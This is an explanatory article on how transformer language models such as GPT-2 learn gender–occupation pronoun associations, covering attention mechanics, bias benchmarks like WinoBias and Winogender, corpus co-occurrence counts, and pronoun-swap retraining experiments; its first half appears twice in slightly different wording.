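# Transformer attention, next-token training and gender stereotypes about occupations

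## Transformers, next-word prediction and gendered occupations

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Chatbots write by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. When the text mentions a person by occupation, language models tend to continue with the pronoun people commonly associate with the job. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that after the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. After "The man said that", the figures were 2.4% for "she" and 31.5% for "he".

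"She" was about seven times as likely as "he" after "the nurse", and "he" was about thirteen times as likely as "she" after "the man". In both cases, most of the probability went to other words.

### From the prompt to a pronoun

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. One half of their network processed the source sentence and the other generated the translation. Most language models since then have used a single stack of layers between the input text and the prediction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a useful account of the computation in these layers.

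The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The nurse said that" becomes four tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training, and combines it with information about the token's position. The resulting vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum at each position. Every later component reads from this sum and adds its output to it. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer. The largest version has 48 layers with 25 heads each.

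An attention head lets one position copy information from earlier positions. From the residual stream at each position, the head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update the position of "that", the head multiplies the query at "that" with the key at each position (a dot product), which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The head then mixes the value vectors in those proportions. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions at once:

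Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query or key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and when scores are very large, small changes to them barely affect the softmax output, which slows learning. Dividing by √d counteracts this. The model also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so a token cannot use text that comes after it.

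Suppose the scaled scores at "that" are 1 for "The", 3 for "nurse", 0 for "said" and 1 for "that". The softmax turns these into weights of about 10%, 76%, 4% and 10%, so the value vector of "nurse" dominates the mixture. Elhage and colleagues point out that separate parameters determine where a head reads from and what it copies, so we can't tell from the weights alone what the head copied. A head could put 76% of its weight on "nurse" and pass on only that the word is a singular noun.

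The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the same parameters for all of them. In the original transformer, it expands each position's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512.

In the nurse example, the two prompts differ only in their second word, and the model makes its prediction at the last word, "that", whose embedding is identical in both. Feed-forward layers cannot move information between positions, so the whole difference between 22.4% and 2.4% must come from information carried by attention heads. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which can only learn how often one token directly follows another. Such a model would give the same pronoun probabilities for the nurse and the man. Attention is therefore necessary for the effect, but it may not strengthen the association,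 since the heads may only pass along what the embeddings and feed-forward layers supply.

At the end of the stack, the model multiplies the final vector at "that" by an output matrix. This produces a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The softmax divides all of them by the same total, which cancels when we compare two words:

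log [P(she) / P(he)] = logit(she) − logit(he)

This quantity, the log-odds, is zero when the pronouns are equally likely, about +1.98 after "The nurse said that" and about −2.57 after "The man said that" (using natural logarithms). Vig and colleagues use the plain ratio of the two probabilities to trace the effect to individual heads and neurons.

Training adjusts all of these parameters so that the model gives as high a probability as possible, on average, to the token that comes next in its training text. The objective contains nothing about gender, and neither does the architecture. The output of an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters barely changed when Vig and colleagues swapped the occupation for a gendered word.

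### Stereotypes and individual people

Predicting "he" after "the man" follows from what the words mean, while predicting "she" after "the nurse" does not, although the two look like the same behaviour. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a benchmark built around this difference, separates lexical gender (woman/she) from stereotypical gender (nurse/she), which varies between cultures and over time. A gender–occupation stereotype is a widely held association between a job and a gender that is not part of the job's definition.

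Such an association can be a good statistical guide. Women made up 90% of nurses in the US labour figures for 2017. In the GPT-2 example, "she" gets 88% of the two pronouns' combined probability, which is close to that share. One prompt is no evidence that GPT-2 tracks the labour market in general, and the proportions in the text it learned from may be quite different. Someone who had to guess the gender of an unknown nurse and wanted to be right as often as possible would say "she" every time.

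Someone who assumes that every nurse is a woman will be wrong about every male nurse. The 90% share of women describes nurses as a group, and the prompt contains no information about which nurse is speaking. Probabilities of 88% for "she" and 12% for "he" at least preserve that uncertainty, but a finished sentence has to contain one word, and a program that always picks the likelier pronoun will turn a 90% majority into 100%. The pronoun also may not refer to the nurse at all. In "The nurse said that she", "she" could be a patient from the previous paragraph. A prompt like this therefore measures which pronoun the model predicts near the word "nurse", which is close to, but not the same as, the gender it assigns to the nurse.

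### Earlier evidence from word embeddings

Researchers found gender stereotypes in static word embeddings before the transformer existed. These embeddings give each word one fixed vector regardless of context, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Differences between the vectors often capture relationships. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so adding and subtracting vectors can complete analogies. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that this arithmetic produces the analogy in the title when the vectors are trained on Google News. They also ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she", and found homemaker, nurse and receptionist at the "she" end and maestro, skipper and protege at the "he"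 end. US crowd workers agreed that the associations matched common stereotypes.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) looked beyond gender. Using a standard embedding model trained on web text, they reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test.

Word embeddings reflect the wider contexts that words share, not just how often words appear together. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "nurse". The phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers mention gender when they find it unusual. A direct count would therefore associate "nurse" with "male", but its vector lies closer to "female". Transformers also begin with an embedding for each token, so an association of this kind can be present before any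 attention is computed.

### How researchers test for the stereotype

The simplest test is an occupation template, a sentence frame with a slot for the job. Vig and colleagues filled 17 templates with 169 professions, 2,873 prompts in all, and compared the probabilities of the pronouns. They took some of the templates from Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), who ran the comparison in reverse in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. For language models, Lu and colleagues put the pronoun first, as in "He is a", and measured the probability of the occupation. The order matters because "he" may simply be more common than "she". For the frequencies in a body of text, the rules of probability give:

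log [P(she | nurse) / P(he | nurse)] = log [P(nurse | she) / P(nurse | he)] + log [P(she) / P(he)]

The last term is the same for every occupation. It contributes to a masculine default, a general preference for "he", which researchers have to separate from differences in pronoun preference between occupations such as nurse and engineer. Putting the pronoun first removes this term. The remaining gaps can be small. In Lu and colleagues' example, which used an older type of network, "doctor" was about 5% more likely after "He is a" than after "She is a", and "nurse" was about 2% less likely.

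WinoBias, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, uses two occupations per sentence. Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions refer to the same person. The dataset has 3,160 sentences and 40 occupations, and a typical pair, as Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) quote it in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, reads:

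- The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients.
- The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients.

The pronoun refers to the physician both times, because the person with too many clients is the one who hires help. The first sentence is pro-stereotypical, since most US physicians are men, and the second is anti-stereotypical. A system passes if it does equally well on both kinds. These are "Type 1" sentences, which can be resolved only with knowledge of the world. In "Type 2" sentences, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", grammar is enough. Zhao and colleagues tested three coreference systems, which scored on average 21.1 points lower on anti-stereotypical sentences (on F1, an accuracy measure out of 100). The neural system's score fell from 76.0 to 49.4 on Type 1 and from 88.7 to 75.2 on Type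 2.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) presents Winogender, a set of 720 sentences covering 60 occupations. Each sentence contains a person identified by occupation, another participant, and a pronoun that refers to one of them. In one sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic. Its twin says "she was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Each sentence also has versions with "he" and "they". Human readers agreed with the intended answer 94.9% of the time. Changing "he" to "she" should never change the answer, but it did in 68% of pairs for a rule-based system, 28% for a statistical one and 13% for a neural one.

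Neither dataset can test a language model directly, because a language model outputs probabilities for words and doesn't mark which words refer to the same person. Vig and colleagues therefore turned the sentences into prompts. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they compared the probability of "was caring", which implies that "she" is the nurse, with that of "was screaming", which implies that "she" is the farmer.

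*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of sentences, written by crowd workers, that differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, the first sentence describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the second replaces "female" with "male". Of the 1,508 pairs, 262 concern gender, and only some of those involve a job. The test is for masked language models, which fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides. It hides each shared word in turn, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to those words, and counts how often the more stereotypical sentence scores higher. For a model without the stereotypes, this should happen in 50% of pairs. For three widely used models, it happened in between 57.3% and 64.9% of the gender pairs.

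GPT-2 and its successors read only from left to right, so this score is hard to apply to them. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can use ordinary log-probabilities instead. But then the model scores most of the astrophysicist sentence before it reaches "female" or "male", and the general frequency of those two words affects the result, which Nangia and colleagues designed their score to prevent.

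### Weaknesses of the tests

The sentences are artificial, and WinoBias is deliberately hard. One version of the neural system, trained on text without names, had a 21.3-point gap on Type 1, but its score fell only half a point when Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary documents, because real text usually contains other clues. A large gap on WinoBias therefore shows that a system relies on a stereotype when it has little other evidence, but is a poor estimate of how often it would make mistakes in practice. Rudinger and colleagues say that their sentences can demonstrate bias but cannot prove its absence, so a small gap is not reassuring either. The datasets have also been public for years, and Kotek and colleagues wrote new sentences in 2023 because they suspected that models had already been trained on WinoBias.

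Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found typos in Winogender and sentences that broke its template rules. Winogender also treated different forms of a pronoun as equivalent, although models have more trouble resolving "him" and "her" as objects than "he" and "she". Their paper, *WinoPron*, presents a corrected version.

Most of the tests assume two genders. Winogender includes "they", but the word is hard to score because it can also refer to several people. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", "they" may well be the accountant's clients. Vig and colleagues found that in the smallest GPT-2, the probability of "they" after "The [occupation] said that" ranged from 0.2% to 4.2%, compared with 1.1% to 31.8% for "he".

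WinoBias defines the stereotype for each occupation by which gender holds the majority of its jobs in US labour statistics. It treats "she" as the pro-stereotypical pronoun for an accountant because 61% of accountants in those figures are women, although I doubt many people think of accountancy as women's work.

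## Transformers, next-word prediction and gendered occupations

A language model is a program that takes text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Chatbots write by using those probabilities to pick a word, adding it to the text and repeating. When the text mentions a person by occupation, language models tend to continue with the pronoun that people commonly associate with the job. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) report this pattern in GPT-2, a well-studied model that OpenAI released in 2019. After the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of about 22.4% and "he" about 3.1%. After "The man said that", the figures were 2.4% for "she" and 31.5% for "he".

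"She" was about seven times as likely as "he" after the nurse, and "he" was about thirteen times as likely as "she" after the man. In both cases, most of the probability went to other words.

### From the prompt to a pronoun

GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. In their version, one half of the network processed the source sentence and the other generated the translation. Most language models since then have a single stack of layers from the input text to the prediction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a useful account of what happens in those layers.

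The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "The nurse said that" is four tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training, and combines it with information about the token's position in the text. The resulting vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each position. Every later component reads from this sum and adds its output to it. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads followed by a feed-forward layer. The largest version has 48 layers with 25 heads each.

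An attention head lets one position copy information from earlier positions. From the residual stream at each position, the head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update the position of "that", the head multiplies the query at "that" with the key at each position (a dot product), which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The head then mixes the value vectors in those proportions. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions at once:

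Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of components in each query or key. Dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large, and when scores are very large, the softmax hardly responds to small changes in them, which slows learning. Dividing by √d counteracts this. The model also sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so a token cannot use text that comes after it.

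Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scaled scores at "that" are 1 for "The", 3 for "nurse", 0 for "said" and 1 for "that" itself. The softmax gives weights of about 10%, 76%, 4% and 10%, so the value vector of "nurse" dominates the mixture. The weights don't show what the head copied because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, where a head reads from is separable from what it carries over. A head could put 76% of its weight on "nurse" and pass on only that the word is a singular noun.

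The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the same parameters for all of them. In the original transformer, it expands each position's vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets any negative numbers to zero, and compresses the result back to 512.

In the nurse example, the two prompts differ only in their second word, and the model makes its prediction at the last word, "that", whose embedding is identical in both. Feed-forward layers cannot move information between positions, so the difference between 22.4% and 2.4% must depend on information carried by attention heads. Elhage and colleagues describe the limiting case, a transformer with no layers, which can only learn how often one token directly follows another and so would predict the same pronouns for the nurse and the man. Attention is therefore necessary for the effect, but it may not strengthen the association,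 since the heads may only deliver what the embeddings and feed-forward layers supply.

At the end of the stack, the model multiplies the final vector at "that" by an output matrix. This produces a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The softmax divides all of them by the same total, which cancels in a comparison of two words:

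log [P(she) / P(he)] = logit(she) − logit(he)

This quantity, the log-odds, is zero when the pronouns are equally likely. With natural logarithms, it is about +1.98 after "The nurse said that" and about −2.57 after "The man said that". Vig and colleagues use the plain ratio of the two probabilities to trace the effect to individual attention heads and neurons.

Training adjusts all of these parameters so that the model gives the highest possible probability, on average, to the actual next token in its training text. That objective does not include gender, and the architecture has no built-in stereotype. When Vig and colleagues replaced the occupation with a gendered word, the output of an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters barely changed.

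### Stereotypes and individual people

A language model can predict "he" after "the man" and "she" after "the nurse", but only the first prediction follows from what the words mean. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a benchmark built around this difference, separates lexical gender (woman/she) from stereotypical gender (nurse/she), which varies between cultures and over time. A gender–occupation stereotype is a widely held association between a job and a gender that is not part of the job's definition.

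Such an association can be a good statistical guide. In the US labour figures for 2017, women made up 90% of nurses, so someone guessing the gender of an unknown nurse would be right most often by always saying "she". GPT-2 assigned "she" a similar share, 88% of the total probability for the two pronouns. This match on one prompt is not evidence that GPT-2 tracks the labour market in general, and GPT-2 learned from text, where the proportions may be quite different.

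If 90% of nurses are women, someone who assumes that every nurse is a woman will be wrong about every male nurse. The 90% describes nurses as a group, and the prompt contains no information about which nurse is speaking. Probabilities of 88% for "she" and 12% for "he" preserve that uncertainty, but a finished sentence has to contain one word, and a program that always picks the more likely pronoun will write "she" every time. The pronoun also may not refer to the nurse. In "The nurse said that she", "she" could be a patient from the previous paragraph. A prompt like this measures which pronoun the model expects near the word "nurse", which is close to a guess about the nurse's gender but not the same.

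### Earlier evidence from word embeddings

Before the transformer existed, researchers found gender stereotypes in static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. These vectors are learned from the words that appear near each word in a large body of text, and the differences between them often capture relationships. The step from "man" to "woman" roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen", so arithmetic on the vectors can complete analogies. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the same arithmetic on vectors trained on Google News produces the analogy in their title. They also ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. US crowd workers agreed that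 the associations matched common stereotypes.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) studied other biases as well as gender. Using a standard model trained on web text, they reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test.

Word embeddings reflect the wider contexts that words share, not just how often words appear together. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", because writers often leave common assumptions unsaid. A direct count would therefore associate nursing with men, but the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female". Transformers also begin with an embedding for each token, so an association of this kind can be present before the first attention layer.

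### How researchers test for the stereotype

The simplest test is an occupation template, a sentence frame with a slot for the job. Vig and colleagues filled 17 templates with 169 professions, 2,873 prompts in all, and compared the probabilities of the pronouns. They took some of the templates from Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), who ran the comparison in reverse in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. For language models, Lu and colleagues put the pronoun first, as in "He is a", and measured the probability of the occupation. The order matters because "he" may simply be more common than "she". For the frequencies in a body of text, the rules of probability give:

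log [P(she | nurse) / P(he | nurse)] = log [P(nurse | she) / P(nurse | he)] + log [P(she) / P(he)]

The last term is the same for every occupation. It contributes to a masculine default, a general preference for "he", which researchers have to separate from differences between occupations such as nurse and engineer. Putting the pronoun first removes this term. The remaining gaps can be small. In Lu and colleagues' example, "doctor" was about 5% more likely after "He is a" than after "She is a", and "nurse" was about 2% less likely.

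WinoBias, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, uses two occupations per sentence. Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions refer to the same person. The dataset has 3,160 sentences and 40 occupations, and a typical pair, which Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) quote in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, reads:

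- The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients.
- The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients.

The pronoun refers to the physician both times, because the person with too many clients is the one who hires help. The first sentence is pro-stereotypical, since 62% of physicians in the US figures are men, and the second is anti-stereotypical. A system passes if it does equally well on pro- and anti-stereotypical sentences. These "Type 1" sentences can be resolved only with knowledge of the world, whereas grammar is enough for "Type 2" sentences, such as "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient". Zhao and colleagues tested three coreference systems and found that they scored an average of 21.1 points lower (on F1, an accuracy measure out of 100) when the answer went against the stereotype. The neural system's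 score fell from 76.0 to 49.4 on Type 1 and from 88.7 to 75.2 on Type 2.

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) published Winogender in a paper also titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Winogender's 720 sentences cover 60 occupations, and each sentence mentions one occupation and one other participant. In one example, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late", so "she" is the paramedic. Another version ends with "she was already dead", so "she" is the passenger. Each version also comes with "he" and "they". Human readers agreed with the intended answer 94.9% of the time. Changing "he" to "she" should never change the answer, but it did in 68% of pairs for a rule-based system, 28% for a statistical one and 13% for a neural one.

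Neither dataset can be used directly to test a language model, because a language model outputs probabilities for words rather than links between them. Vig and colleagues therefore turned the sentences into prompts. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they compared the probability of "was caring", which implies that "she" is the nurse, with that of "was screaming", which implies that "she" is the farmer.

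*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses 1,508 pairs of sentences written by crowd workers. The sentences in each pair differ only in the group they mention, such as a discovery "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist" and the same sentence with "male". Of these pairs, 262 concern gender, though not specifically jobs. The test is for masked language models, which fill in a hidden word using the text on both sides. It hides each shared word in turn, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to those words, and counts how often the more stereotypical sentence scores higher. A model without the stereotypes should score 50%. On the gender pairs, three widely used models scored between 57.3% and 64.9%.

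This score is hard to apply to GPT-2 and its successors because they read only from left to right. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers can use log-probabilities for such models. But then the model scores most of the astrophysicist sentence before it reaches "female" or "male", and the general frequency of those two words affects the result, which Nangia and colleagues designed their score to prevent.

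### Weaknesses of the tests

The WinoBias sentences are artificial and deliberately hard. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in ordinary documents, a version of the neural system with a 21.3-point gap on Type 1 lost only half a point, because real text usually offers other clues. A large gap on WinoBias therefore shows that the system relies on a stereotype when it has few other clues, but is a poor estimate of how often it would make mistakes in practice.

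A small gap is weak evidence that a model is unbiased. Rudinger and colleagues warn that their sentences can demonstrate bias but not prove its absence. Veloso and Schütze found that switching off neurons can improve a model's scores on bias tests while making it worse at matching "woman" with "she". The datasets have also been public for years, and Kotek and colleagues wrote new sentences in 2023 because they suspected that models had trained on WinoBias.

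Some of Winogender's faults are plain errors. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024), who built *WinoPron* as a corrected version, found typos in the original dataset and sentences that broke its own template rules. The original also treated different forms of a pronoun as equivalent, although every model they tested had more trouble with object forms such as "him".

Most of the tests cover only two genders. Winogender includes "they", but the word is hard to score because it can also refer to several people. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", "they" may well be the clients. Vig and colleagues measured the probability of "they" after "The [occupation] said that" in a compressed version of GPT-2. It ranged from 0.2% to 4.2%, compared with 1.1% to 31.8% for "he".

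Studies differ in how they decide which gender is stereotypical for an occupation. WinoBias uses the majority gender in US labour statistics, so "she" is the pro-stereotypical pronoun for an accountant because 61% of accountants in those statistics are women, even if people don't think of accountancy as women's work. Kotek and colleagues instead chose occupations from studies of how English speakers perceive them, reasoning that training text probably follows perceptions more closely than official statistics. The choice can make a large difference. Women were 38.5% of US managers in the labour statistics that Rudinger and colleagues used, but only 5.18% of the mentions of "manager" in a large collection of web news were female, and none of the three systems they tested predicted any female managers.

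## Co-occurrence in training text and what happens when it is changed

Researchers looking for the origin of a model's stereotype can start with the text it learned from. Two words co-occur when they appear in the same stretch of text, which may be a sentence, a window of ten words or a whole document, depending on the study. Researchers can count how often "nurse" and "she" appear in the same sentence across billions of words without running a model. To find out whether a model learned anything from those sentences, they have to change the sentences and repeat part of the training.

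### Counts, frequencies and mutual information

Suppose a corpus contains one million sentences, with these invented counts:

| | Sentences with "he" | Sentences with "she" | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containing "engineer" | 240 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Containing "nurse" | 60 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Whole corpus | 60,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

The simplest measure is the co-occurrence count, such as the 120 sentences that contain both "nurse" and "she". Counts grow with the size of the corpus and with how common each word is, so they are hard to compare between occupations.

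A conditional frequency divides the number of sentences that contain both the occupation and the pronoun by the number that contain the occupation. Of the sentences with "nurse", 12% also contain "she" and 6% contain "he", so the log-odds of "she" over "he" are +0.69. For "engineer", the frequencies are 2% and 24%, and the log-odds are −2.48. Next-token training pushes a model towards frequencies like these, although the model uses all the preceding text, not just the occupation word.

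Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the number of shared sentences with the number to expect if the two words were unrelated:

PMI(w, g) = log [P(w, g) / (P(w) P(g))]

Here w is the occupation and g is the pronoun. "He" appears in 6% of all sentences, so chance alone would put it in 60 of the 1,000 sentences with "nurse". It appears in exactly 60, and the PMI is log 1, or zero. Chance would put "she" in 20 of them, but it appears in 120, so the PMI is log 6, or about 1.79. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?*, subtract one from the other to get a single score for each word:

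δ(w) = PMI(w, she) − PMI(w, he)

The score is the log-odds for the word minus the log-odds for the whole corpus, which are −1.10 here because "he" is three times as common as "she". The subtraction removes the masculine default, as does putting the pronoun first in a template. The score is +1.79 for "nurse" and −1.39 for "engineer".

A word can have a δ of zero even when one pronoun appears near it more often than the other. In this corpus, an occupation that shared 60 sentences with "he" and 20 with "she" would have a δ of zero, but guessing "he" would still be right three times out of four.

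### When the pronoun refers to someone else

Co-occurrence counts include words that appear near each other, whether or not they refer to the same person (co-reference). The sentence "She went to see the doctor" adds one to the count for "doctor" and "she", although the woman is the patient and the doctor's gender isn't given. If the next sentence is "He gave her a prescription", the reader learns that the doctor is a man, but a sentence-level count still pairs "doctor" only with "she", because the second sentence doesn't contain the word "doctor".

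A longer window would include the "he", along with the pronouns for everyone else in the passage. These errors may not cancel out. If a corpus contained many stories about women visiting doctors, "doctor" would often co-occur with female words even if none of the doctors were women.

In some training sentences that mention a nurse, "she" refers to a patient. How much these sentences hurt a model's performance depends on the test. They are relevant to predicting what follows "The nurse said that", because the next pronoun may also refer to a patient. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model can tell who a pronoun refers to, they are misleading, and a model that relied on plain co-occurrence would make mistakes.

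### Pronouns and jobs in real corpora

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, counted pronouns in four corpora used to train early language models. Sentences with male pronouns outnumbered those with female pronouns by about 1.4 to 1 in BooksCorpus and by more than 3 to 1 in a news corpus, Wikipedia and a sample of WebText, the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2.

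They also counted how many of these sentences contained one of the WinoBias occupations. In the WebText sample, 2.35% of the sentences with a male pronoun contained a stereotypically male job and 1.13% a stereotypically female one. For sentences with a female pronoun, the figures were 1.55% and 1.74%. There were 299,000 sentences of the first kind and only 95,500 of the second, so multiplying out gives a result that the percentages hide:

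| WebText sample | With a male pronoun | With a female pronoun | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male jobs | about 7,000 | about 1,500 | −0.42 |
| Stereotypically female jobs | about 3,400 | about 1,700 | +0.43 |

Even the stereotypically female jobs appeared with male pronouns twice as often as with female ones. The stereotype is still in the data, since δ is positive for one group and negative for the other, but the masculine default is larger than the difference that favours "she". These are totals for each group, so a single job such as "nurse" may look different. The pattern also varies between corpora. In Wikipedia, stereotypically female jobs appeared in 3.39% of sentences with male pronouns and 3.39% of those with female pronouns, so δ is zero.

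In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) searched a much larger corpus for 220 occupations and retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each. The corpus, Dolma, is an open collection of about three trillion tokens that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its first OLMo models. The researchers split the documents into sentences and counted gendered terms in those that mentioned the occupation. The male list has 15 terms, including "he", "his", "man", "father" and "husband". For each occupation, they divided the number of female terms by the total number of gendered terms.

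Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. Most of these fit familiar stereotypes about care, the home and support work, and the highest female share was 84.8%, for "homemaker". Thaler and colleagues also compared the shares with US labour statistics and found that, for most occupations, women made up a smaller share of the gendered mentions in Dolma than of the workers. Men are therefore over-represented in the training text itself, which complicates a comparison between OLMo's output and the labour market.

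The results by sector show the same masculine default. Thaler and colleagues measured how far each sector was from an even split, on a scale where 0 means half male and half female and 0.5 means entirely one gender. Construction scored 0.37, computing and mathematics 0.32, and architecture and engineering 0.31. Healthcare support scored only 0.01, but women hold most care jobs in the United States, so a nearly even split in the text under-represents them there too.

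The cleaning sector scored 0.02, although it has only four occupations, including "homemaker". The score could not be the average of the four jobs' distances from an even split, because "homemaker" is 0.35 away and would make the average higher. It must therefore come from the sector's combined share, in which jobs that lean in opposite directions cancel out, so a sector can score near zero and still contain strongly stereotyped jobs.

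Some of the word lists are also questionable. The occupations include "model", "judge" and "principal", which have other common meanings, and "waiter" and "headmaster", which writers use mostly for men. A sentence about a waitress does not count towards "waiter". The male terms include the word "male" itself, so "male nurse" raises the male share of nursing, a distortion that Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out. I would not rely on the exact share for any single occupation, but these problems are unlikely to explain why 192 of the 220 occupations do not lean female.

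### Swapping pronouns and retraining

Counting the pronouns near an occupation can't show that they cause a model's preference, because the model could have learned it from other clues that accompany the pronouns, such as first names. Changing only the pronouns and repeating the training is a more direct test, but it requires the original training data in its original order and copies of the model saved partway through training (checkpoints). Few developers publish all of these.

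An early test used Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI built for such experiments. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, took four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters back to a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end of training. They then repeated this last 7% of training on the same text, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21%.

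The effect was measured by turning WinoBias into multiple-choice questions. One sentence reads "The mover greeted the librarian and asked the librarian where the books were." The model must replace "the librarian" with either "him" or "her". A score of 1 means the model always chooses the stereotypical pronoun, and 0.5 means it has no overall preference for the stereotype. Nothing in the sentence indicates the librarian's gender, so this version measures the association between the job and the pronoun more than the ability to resolve references.

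The score fell in every model that Biderman and colleagues retrained. In the largest, it fell below 0.5, which means the model now favoured the anti-stereotypical pronoun. The share of stereotypical choices on the gender part of CrowS-Pairs also fell, especially in the larger models. Performance on LAMBADA, a general test of predicting the last word of a passage, hardly changed.

This is good evidence that pronouns in the training text affect the model's choices, but the intervention removed masculine pronouns everywhere, whether or not the text mentioned a job, so it changed both the masculine default and the differences between occupations. A model that answered "her" to every question would score 0.5 and look unbiased if half of the stereotypical answers were "her".

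However, a general shift towards "her" cannot explain a score below 0.5, because that score requires the model to choose "her" more often for stereotypically male jobs than for stereotypically female ones. The invented corpus illustrates a possible cause. If no sentence contains both pronouns, replacing every "he" with "she" gives "engineer" 260 sentences with "she" and "nurse" only 180, because "engineer" originally had more pronouns near it. Biderman and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest that larger models learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns and so respond more strongly to the change.

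Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran a more targeted experiment on OLMo 2, a later family of open models, in versions with one billion and seven billion parameters. It had these steps:

1. They chose a checkpoint and selected the WinoBias items on which the model showed a gender bias at that point.
2. In the batch of training text just before that checkpoint, they found the documents that mentioned the professions in those items.
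3. They swapped the gender of the pronouns in these documents and left the rest of the batch alone.
4. They restored the model to its state at the start of the batch and trained it on the altered text, in the same order and with the same settings.
5. They tested the new checkpoint on the selected items and compared it with models retrained on the original text.

They treated bias towards "he" and bias towards "she" separately. They retrained the smaller model over 500 steps (parameter updates), targeting 82 male-biased and 91 female-biased items. They retrained the larger model over 150 steps, targeting 29 male-biased and 18 female-biased items. The swaps affected between 4.5% and 12.1% of the documents in a batch, but only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens.

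Nadkarni and colleagues ran each condition three times because they had found that training twice on identical data from the same starting point gave different results. They attribute the differences to the way the work is divided among many processors. The repeated runs on unaltered text are especially important because the items were ones on which the original model happened to be biased. A second run could look less biased by luck, and comparing it only with the original checkpoint would make that look like an effect of the swap.

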